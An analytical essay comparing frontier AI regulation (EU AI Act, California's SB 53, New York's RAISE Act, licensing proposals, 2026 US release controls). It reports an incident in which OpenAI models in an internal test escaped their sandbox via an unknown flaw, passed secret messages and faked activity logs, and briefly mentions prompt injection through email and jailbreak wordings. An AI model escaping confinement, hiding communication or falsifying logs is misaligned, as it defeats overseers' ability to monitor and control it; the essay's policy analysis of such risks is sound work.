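Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have improved quite suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. It is clearer that users keep finding abilities after release, so no developer can test for everything beforehand. For instance, users discovered that telling a model to reason step by step made it much better at some problems, without any further training.

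Another reason is that safeguards on a released model are unreliable. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant reading it send the user's private data to a stranger. Developers often cannot tell which requests are harmful, because the same marketing text could serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

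Models can also spread beyond their developers. Training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a copy costs far less. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them online in breach of the terms. Thieves can take a model even before its developer releases it.

If these claims are right, a law that applies only once a product goes on sale applies too late. The Hugging Face attack supports this. OpenAI had switched off its models' cyber safeguards for an internal hacking test and confined them to a network whose only outside link was a service for fetching software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with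 internet access. OpenAI had not yet released the most capable of these models.

### Standards, visibility and compliance

One of the proposal's three parts is a process in which governments, companies, academics and consumer groups would develop safety standards together, some of which could later become law. Anderljung and colleagues suggested four initial standards. Developers would assess each model for dangerous abilities and for how well they can control it, let outside experts examine it, follow a fixed protocol for using the results to decide whether to release it, and reassess it as new information arrives.

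Regulators would also need to see what developers are doing, through mandatory reports, audits and whistleblower protections. Finally, they would need a way to make companies comply. This could range from voluntary certification to a supervisory authority that could investigate, fine and publicly name offenders, or to licences for the riskiest models.

The paper argues against relying on self-regulation, though it accepts that voluntary schemes spread good practice and build up the testing firms and expertise that a law would later need. AI development can harm people outside the companies, and a standard protects them only if companies follow it. A voluntary scheme gives regulators no power to demand records, inspect sites or bar repeat offenders from the market. The paper does not show that companies would break their promises, and in July 2023 there was hardly any track record to examine.

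It also warns against rushing. Early rules could lock in poor practices or burden safety research, and an agency without expert staff could end up serving the companies it regulates. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted governments to start on standards and visibility immediately, but to hold back the harsher tools until there was stronger evidence of danger.

### Following one's own policy or meeting a public standard

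A regime of this kind covers developers above a set threshold, usually of training compute. Each covered developer must publish or file documents about its safety practices and report serious incidents by a deadline. A public authority checks these submissions and, if the law allows, investigates further. Developers that break the rules face penalties.

Two laws can share all these steps and still demand very different things, because one requires a developer to follow its own policy and the other requires it to meet a government standard. Suppose a company's tests find that its new model can guide a novice through most of the steps to make a dangerous pathogen. In its frontier safety framework, the company promised to release such a model only if filters block 99% of requests for such help, but the filters block 90%. If the law requires the company to follow its own policy, it can improve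 the filters, hold the model back, or change the policy to 90%. If the government sets the standard at 99%, the company can only improve the filters or hold the model back.

Requiring companies to follow their own safety policies still stops them from quietly ignoring those policies. A company that wants to lower its standards has to do so publicly, where critics and customers can object. Legislators can also impose this requirement without knowing which safety practices work. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

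Such a duty rewards vagueness, because a promise of "appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise of 99%. SaferAI found many frameworks full of phrases like "may consider" even before any law penalised a breach, and legal advice is unlikely to have made them more precise since.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every developer that puts such a model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to firms that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models.

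Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is presumed to pose such a risk. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American laws. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of it becoming clear that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of rules for frontier AI, concludes that the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any US state law.

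Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to protect the models against theft, and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act does not define how much mitigation is enough, but the code of practice, published in July 2025, gives some guidance. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security write a framework, define in advance the level of risk they will accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report justifying each model's release. Each company still chooses the level, but it has to defend its choice to the AI Office, which can disagree.

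The code also sets deadlines for a first report on an incident:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, though the Act binds them both.

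The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. By early December 2026 the Commission had held its powers for only four months, so it is too soon to judge how strictly it will use them.

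### The bill that California rejected

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which was much stronger than the law the state has now. According to Mission Local, it would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, to have outside auditors check their safety practices every year, and to be able to shut a model down completely. The final text also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Penalties for the most serious violations could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for repeat violations.

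Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections, quoted by KQED, was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". This was a reasonable criticism of size thresholds, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, also uses them.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has an interest in saying so, but the bill's text partly supports him. Reportable incidents included a model acting in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The claim that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack is weaker. Its annual audits would have begun in 2026, and an auditor could easily have missed a flaw in one test environment.

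The full shutdown requirement was among the bill's most controversial provisions, and CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan include it. CSIS also observes that the most burdensome state proposals have failed, while those that match what companies already do have become law.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

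Large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or evading control.

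The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of them. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The wording seems to let a company weaken its framework, release a model under the new terms and publish the change a few weeks later.

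By the day of release, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, though it may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger the public. It must normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary every three months of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The law protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation.

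SB 53 also prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This closes a gap in federal consumer law, because the prohibition applies even if the statement doesn't mislead a customer.

Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have some of these duties too. They must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical incidents and avoid false statements. But SB 53's civil penalty, of up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large developers, so the law sets no fine for most violations by smaller ones.

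### What counts as an incident

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
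- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The last of these does not require any harm, but it excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

State officials concluded that the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, and KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The law's text is less clear, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive it. Mission Local reports that, according to METR, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. METR published this in late August, after a state official told legislators on 10 August that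 the attack did not qualify. A regulator could plausibly argue that the deception was reportable, but would also have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

Definitions like this are hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its critique of a proposed federal framework, notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and that four years later officials had still not settled which incidents were reportable. A broad definition could also bring a small office more reports of minor faults than it can handle. California's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. But a law meant to warn the state of new dangers is of little use if most incidents become reportable only after someone is injured.

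California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the attack. In November the state sued OpenAI over the company's assurances about testing and alleged breaches of its own policies. SB 53 also penalises these kinds of conduct.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after agreeing changes with legislators. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

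The changes brought New York's law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that they replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill that legislators passed in June had also prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the changes removed that ban.

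New York State Senate's *S. 8828* still differs from California's law in some ways. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten subjects. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred, so it can't delay the deadline by prolonging its own investigation. The law has no whistleblower protections of its own.

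New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme, and the large developers pay for it. The office can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements without a new vote in the legislature. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement that names its main owners and contacts. The statement works as a registration, because the office has no stated power to refuse it on safety grounds. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

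The three laws compare as follows:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or designation by the Commission | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and more than $500 million in revenue | Same as California |
| Central duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a detailed framework and follow it |
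| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general, and the new office for filings |
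| Start | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has since enacted a law on the same model, SB 315, which adds compulsory evaluation by outsiders.

### One dangerous test result under three laws

The three laws would deal quite differently with the company whose filters block 90% of pathogen requests instead of the promised 99%. Suppose it trained its model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and has yearly revenue of $20 billion, so all three laws cover it.

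In California, the test result alone is not a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer. The company would have to tell the state about the result only if it was part of an assessment of risk from internal use, and then only in a confidential summary. If the company released the model without changing its framework, it would break the law and could face a fine of up to $1 million. If it first lowered the promise to 90% and then published the change and its reasons, the release would be lawful. It would also have to publish a summary of the assessment and its result by release day, and could not overstate how well the filters worked.

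New York's law would have nearly the same result from January 2027. The framework would need more detail, and the state's office would have to agree to the timetable for the confidential summaries. A second violation could cost the company $3 million. Neither state's law requires the company to fix the filters or keep the model off the market.

To sell the model in the EU, the company would have to mitigate the risk even if it rewrote its framework. As a signatory of the code, it would also have to justify the 90% figure to the AI Office. The Commission could test the model, order better filters, restrict sales, and fine the company up to $600 million. But the company could release the model without permission, argue that 90% is adequate, and leave the Commission to prove otherwise. It could also avoid most of these duties by keeping the model out of the EU.

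SB 1047 would have made the release unlawful if the remaining risk was unreasonable, even if the release complied with the framework. A court might have taken years to decide whether 90% was reasonable.

Now suppose the company releases the model and someone uses it to make a toxin that seriously injures 12 people. In California and New York, the company might not have to report this, because both laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk to more than 50 people. Under the EU code, it would have 15 days to report serious harm to health, or 10 days if anyone died.

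### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The United States still has no federal law of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published on 4 December 2026 by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals in Congress. One of them, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and would allow the government to block a dangerous model. The bill would leave stronger state laws in force, but it contains no binding federal safety standards.

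This combination would give the government more power over the company in the example than either state has, but the company would not know beforehand what its filters had to achieve. Officials would have to judge each new model individually. That could work well while nobody knows how to write a good standard, though it would depend heavily on how skilled and independent the officials were.

### Compliance on paper

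Critics of SB 53 argue that companies can satisfy it by producing documents. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

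The limits OpenAI set on its investigators show what a power to verify would add. Mission Local reports that the company limited METR and Redwood Research to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They had to accept these terms because they were there by invitation. An inspector with legal powers could have asked for the records from May.

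Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), presents the law as a way to ease the dilemma between regulating too early and too late, because it makes companies disclose what they know but lets them choose their methods.

That is a good reason to start with disclosure, but the evidence has to reach someone who can assess it. Singer and colleagues write that California needs to build its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state also has yet to work out how detailed a framework should be. Its first public summary of incidents, which will be anonymous, is not due until 2027. If officials received no qualifying reports in 2026, the summary will be better evidence of how narrowly the state defines an incident than of how safe the models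 are.

### Compute thresholds that go out of date

Anderljung and colleagues suggested training compute as an initial way to find models that might be dangerous. They mentioned a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which they said was probably more than any model had used by 2023. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment cited outside estimates that only a few models exceeded that threshold.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as methods improve. Suppose developers need only a third as much compute each year to produce the same ability. If a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today, it will take about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year, and a new model that has it will fall outside the laws of California and New York. The compute needed will stay above the EU's threshold through the second year and fall below it in the third, to about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A threshold ten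 times lower would therefore cover new models with that ability for only about two more years. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will also cover more models that are far behind the frontier.

Developers can also make a model more capable without more training, by adding search engines, programming tools and better instructions. SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not these later additions. The revenue test also means that a start-up that spends $5 billion of investors' money on a frontier model, but has not yet sold anything, would be exempt from SB 53's main duties and all its civil penalties.

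The laws handle this differently. The Commission can designate a smaller model directly. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. It can only recommend changes, which need a vote in the legislature to take effect. New York's office will also recommend updates each year, starting in 2028.

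An imprecise threshold does less damage if it decides only who has to test. The developer of a harmless model above the line then has to do some testing and paperwork, and any further duties depend on the results. Missing a dangerous model below the line is a more serious error, because nobody has to look for the danger. This favours a low threshold with light initial duties and a power to designate exceptions. The EU comes closer to this than the American states do.

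### Fines that are small beside revenue

California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about 26 minutes of revenue for the company in the example, while the EU's maximum of $600 million equals about 11 days.

California's limit applies to each violation, so a company that broke its framework on several models and misled the public about it could owe more. But SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. In the earlier example of a $50 million safety measure, fines would have to exceed $30 million to change the developer's decision, which would take 31 separate violations. Publicity may matter more to a large developer than the fine. Anderljung and colleagues note that financial regulators publish the names of firms they punish, and that this can deter others when it accompanies stronger measures. A company found to have broken its own safety policy could also lose customers.

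Simply raising the fines in SB 53 could backfire, because the law punishes companies for breaking promises they write themselves. If breaking a promise to block 99% of dangerous requests could cost $600 million, a prudent company would promise less. Large fines work better when a public authority sets the standard, because a developer can't then reduce its risk of a fine by lowering the target.

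## Licences and approval before release

Under the laws of the EU, California and New York, a developer can release a frontier model and argue with the authorities afterwards. A licensing law would require the developer to show that the model is safe enough before releasing it. The company whose pathogen filters fell short of its own promise would have had to keep its model off the market while officials weighed the evidence. It would have lost money during the delay, but the public would not have been exposed to the model in the meantime, as it is under current laws.

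Regulators in several dangerous industries already require approval in advance. A drug company has to show the US Food and Drug Administration, mainly through clinical trials, that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. An aircraft maker needs the aviation regulator to certify a new design before airlines can fly passengers in it. A utility needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build and run a reactor. All three regulators know roughly what to measure, such as side effects in a trial or cracks in a wing. Much of the dispute about licensing AI is over whether anybody yet knows what to measure in a frontier model.

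### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put licensing at the centre of American debate when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He called for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence of any company that broke safety standards. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests for particular dangers, such as a model copying itself and escaping. He did not want the rules to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

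Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues distinguished two kinds of licence. A licence to deploy would let a developer release a model widely once it had shown that the model met the standards. A licence to develop would apply before training, and could require the developer to protect the model against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks of each new training run.

They doubted that a licence to deploy would be enough on its own. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and employees can leak it. Developers also use new models internally and give them to paid testers, so deployment has no clear starting point. Some companies may never release their best model and instead use it to invent products to sell.

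The Hugging Face attack supports this reasoning better than anything that had happened by 2023. It came from an internal test, so a deployment licence would not have covered it. A development licence could have required a properly sealed test environment, although an inspector might have missed the flaw that the models found.

Governments seldom require permission for research unless the research itself is dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues give two American examples. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone can test it, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, pass security checks and accept inspections. But Anderljung and colleagues also warn that licensing the AI models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

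Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee that had heard Altman testify, proposed a one-page framework in September 2023. It would have required licences for sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and for systems with high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. An independent body would have issued the licences and audited applicants. Developers would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The framework set conditions for how companies operated, but no level of safety that a model had to reach.

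The framework never became law. In September 2025 the same two senators introduced a bill that would require developers to join a government evaluation programme before anyone could use their models in interstate or foreign commerce (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). The Department of Energy would run the programme, which would cover developers whose systems crossed a compute threshold (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

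### What a developer would have to argue

A test score alone does not show that a model is safe to release. Engineers in other industries use test results as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain has required a safety case for every offshore oil installation since the 1990s, a rule it introduced after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

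A safety case for a frontier model would start with a claim, for instance that releasing it will not noticeably increase the chance of a biological attack. The developer would then break this into smaller claims and give evidence for each. A 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and three colleagues sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model cannot cause the harm, that outside controls such as filters would prevent it, that the model would behave well even if it could do harm, or that a trustworthy AI adviser has judged it safe.

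Suppose the developer claims that its filters will stop anyone who wants to make a pathogen, and its evidence is that they block 99% of dangerous requests. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 different wordings has a 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> = 63% chance of getting at least one answer, so the evidence, though accurate, doesn't support the claim. If the developer also closes any account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99<sup>3</sup> = 3%. The developer then also has to show that it can stop people from opening new accounts.

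The main advantage of a safety case over a checklist is that the developer must set out its assumptions, so a reviewer can challenge the weakest one. The regulator also doesn't have to prescribe a method, so the law can stay the same while the science changes.

But a safety case can become a way to justify a decision already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official review found that its safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire, partly because the people preparing it assumed that a type with decades of service was safe anyway. AI developers would write their own safety cases under commercial pressure, and an agency would need staff skilled enough to find what the developers had left out.

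### Shutting out rivals

Many people distrusted the proposals of 2023 because of who supported them. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that October that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Economists call the general problem regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates.

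Licences are especially likely to favour large developers because much of their cost is fixed. If an application costs $20 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on applying, while one with $100 million spends 20%. The agency would also depend on the largest developers for expertise, so its tests would probably suit the way they already work. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* repeated the objection in 2026, warning that government licensing could come to shield established firms from competition.

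Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents. They suggested subsidising smaller applicants, requiring a waiting period before staff can move between regulators and AI companies, and giving many interest groups a say in writing the rules. A high threshold for licensing would also exempt most start-ups. These measures would be less help to a new company trying to reach the frontier, which would still have to complete the same application as OpenAI.

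Ng may have been right about some companies' motives, but a policy can benefit its supporters and still be justified. It is also hard to explain OpenAI's later conduct as a simple wish for barriers. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that when the US government limited the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in June 2026, the company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". OpenAI may have wanted a licence with known rules, or it may have become less supportive of licensing once it had to wait for permission itself.

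### Models that anyone can download

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, gave Anderljung and colleagues feedback on their proposal, and in July 2023 he published an essay against this kind of regulation. He compared a general-purpose model to a pen or a computer, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. He argued that if a law requires such a guarantee before release, developers will keep the models to themselves and offer the public only restricted products.

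The objection is especially strong for models with published weights. If an agency suspends a chatbot's licence, the company can switch the chatbot off. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall them and users can train the safeguards away, so the agency cannot reverse the release by withdrawing its approval later.

An agency could still approve open models by asking whether they would be safe enough with every safeguard removed. Most would pass because they have no ability that could cause a catastrophe. A model that could find thousands of unknown software flaws, as Claude Mythos Preview did, probably would not pass. Howard's prediction is therefore largely right for frontier models, and supporters of licensing have to argue that losing open release of those models is justified.

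Requiring approval before release could mean losing customers as well as research. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five US senators warned the administration that its unpredictable controls were giving buyers more reason to choose open-weight models from China.

American constitutional law may also limit a licensing scheme. US courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before publishing. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections either way.

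### Deciding with weak tests

Anderljung and colleagues themselves wrote that there was no robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous abilities. An agency with poor tests would approve some dangerous models and reject some safe ones. If developers submitted 200 models, 10 of them dangerous, and the test caught half of the dangerous models but also failed 10% of the safe ones, the agency would approve 5 dangerous models and reject 19 safe ones.

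| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | 5 | 171 | 176 |
| Fails the test | 5 | 19 | 24 |

The chance that a released model is dangerous would fall from 5% to 2.8%. That is an improvement, but people who see a government licence may assume that the danger is close to zero. Also, 19 of the 24 rejected models would have been safe.

Weak tests are also a problem for the alternatives to licensing. In this example, a model that fails has only a 21% chance of being dangerous. An authority that had to prove danger before it could withdraw a model would therefore lose most of its cases, including the five in which the model was dangerous. When tests are poor, a legislature has to choose between licensing, which blocks too many models, and enforcement after release, which blocks too few. The choice depends on how bad the worst outcome could be.

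A statute can make the choice easier by specifying whether to approve a model when the evidence is unclear. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Senate, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have given the office 90 days to review a developer's safeguards, with a "presumption of approval", according to FedScoop. Developers would still have had to wait, but they would not have had to prove their safeguards were adequate when nobody knew how to do so. An agency could also approve a model for a few hundred users, watch what happens and then widen access. This works for misuse that shows up quickly in a small group, but not for a model whose first serious failure is a catastrophe.

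### Power over the companies and power within them

Licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold licences or in the government that grants them. Howard worried mainly about the companies. He argued that if AI becomes as powerful as the supporters of licensing expect, limiting full access to a few firms and officials would give them enormous power over everyone else. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a more practical argument against concentration in June 2023. They argued that if most products relied on a few licensed models, a single flaw could affect all of them.

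Roughly five developers work at the frontier today, and the cost of training already keeps most others out, even without a licensing law. Licensing might make the group slightly smaller, but it could also attach conditions to the power these companies now hold unconditionally.

The fear that a government would abuse this power is harder to answer. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, argued in 2026 that an administration able to block a company's revenue could extract concessions, which might begin as safety measures and end as limits on speech. An elected legislature can reduce this danger by listing the grounds on which an agency may refuse a licence and letting courts review each refusal. Neither protection existed when the US government began to control releases that summer.

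### The American release controls of 2026

President Trump signed an order on frontier AI on 2 June (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). According to the law firm Jones Walker, officials had 60 days to build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber abilities, which the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to designate "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

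Just Security, a legal publication, pointed out that the president could not have created a licence by order unless he relied on an existing statute or got Congress to pass a new one. On 12 June the Commerce Department used an existing power, export controls, to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic understood the concern to be a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. The company called the problem narrow and said the government had given no detailed written support for its position.

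Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell foreign users from Americans. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company restored access on 1 July, after the department lifted the controls.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had complied with a government request before anyone forced it to. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told officials who was taking part. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress describes these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and concludes that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". The Center opposes Trump on most issues, but a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the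 same conclusion by late June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

This is a borderline case of a licence, if a licence is permission that a developer must obtain. No rule required OpenAI to ask, and another developer might have risked releasing its model without asking. But the government had just shown that it could take a product off the market without warning, and a company planning a launch would have been foolish to ignore that.

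### Unpublished criteria or a statute

The voluntary testing framework that followed in August stayed private, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center's article, identified these uncertainties in October in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis.

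| | US practice in 2026 | A statutory licence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export controls and informal requests | An act of Congress |
| Models covered | Those the NSA designates, using classified tests | Those that meet a published definition |
| What the developer must show | Unpublished | Compliance with a published standard |
| Time | Up to 30 days for access; no published limit for a block | A deadline in the law |
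| Reasons and appeal | No public duty to give reasons | Written reasons and review by a court |

Official discretion had some advantages. It was fast. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days and OpenAI waited 12 days for clearance, compared with the 90 days in the Senate bill of 2024. Officials could also act on a new danger without waiting for Congress, which had passed no law on frontier AI since ChatGPT appeared. There are also good reasons to keep some tests secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them, and a detailed test of hacking ability could help hackers.

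The criteria can be public even if the tests are classified, just as a driving examiner can keep the route secret while everyone knows that running a red light means failure. Without published criteria, a developer can't tell what to fix before it applies, and the public can't tell what an approval means. An administration that doesn't have to give reasons for blocking a model can also clear a dangerous one without explanation. The classified tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that the NSA never designates could still be dangerous in biology.

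Outsiders also cannot tell whether a government is acting on safety concerns or a grudge. The government had been in dispute with Anthropic for months over military uses of Claude, and had tried to label the company a supply chain risk. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer suspected that this dispute explained the export controls more than fear of the model did, and called the result the worst version of a licensing regime. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It worries that a president could favour a company his family had invested in, or give one political party early access to a new model before an election.

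Anthropic itself did not object to the government having the power to block releases. It asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Discretion is better than having no way to stop a dangerous release in an emergency, but as a permanent system it is worse than a statute because it gives the government the power of a licensing agency without the duties that make such power tolerable. The Center's own proposal would preserve the government's ability to act quickly by having Congress let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote to overturn the decision. A badly written statute would improve little, though. If the law only required an agency to refuse "unreasonable" risks, developers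 would know almost as little as they do now until the agency wrote detailed rules, which can take years and usually attracts lawsuits.

### The MONITOR Act

On 3 December 2026, Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced a bill to give release approval a legal basis, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. He had explained his reasons that September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), where he recalled that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and called the result a failure. He also welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies, but wanted a law requiring every company to have them.

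The MONITOR Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and require developers to get its approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, not government staff, would do the testing. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this a full licensing regime and note that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Stronger state laws would stay in force.

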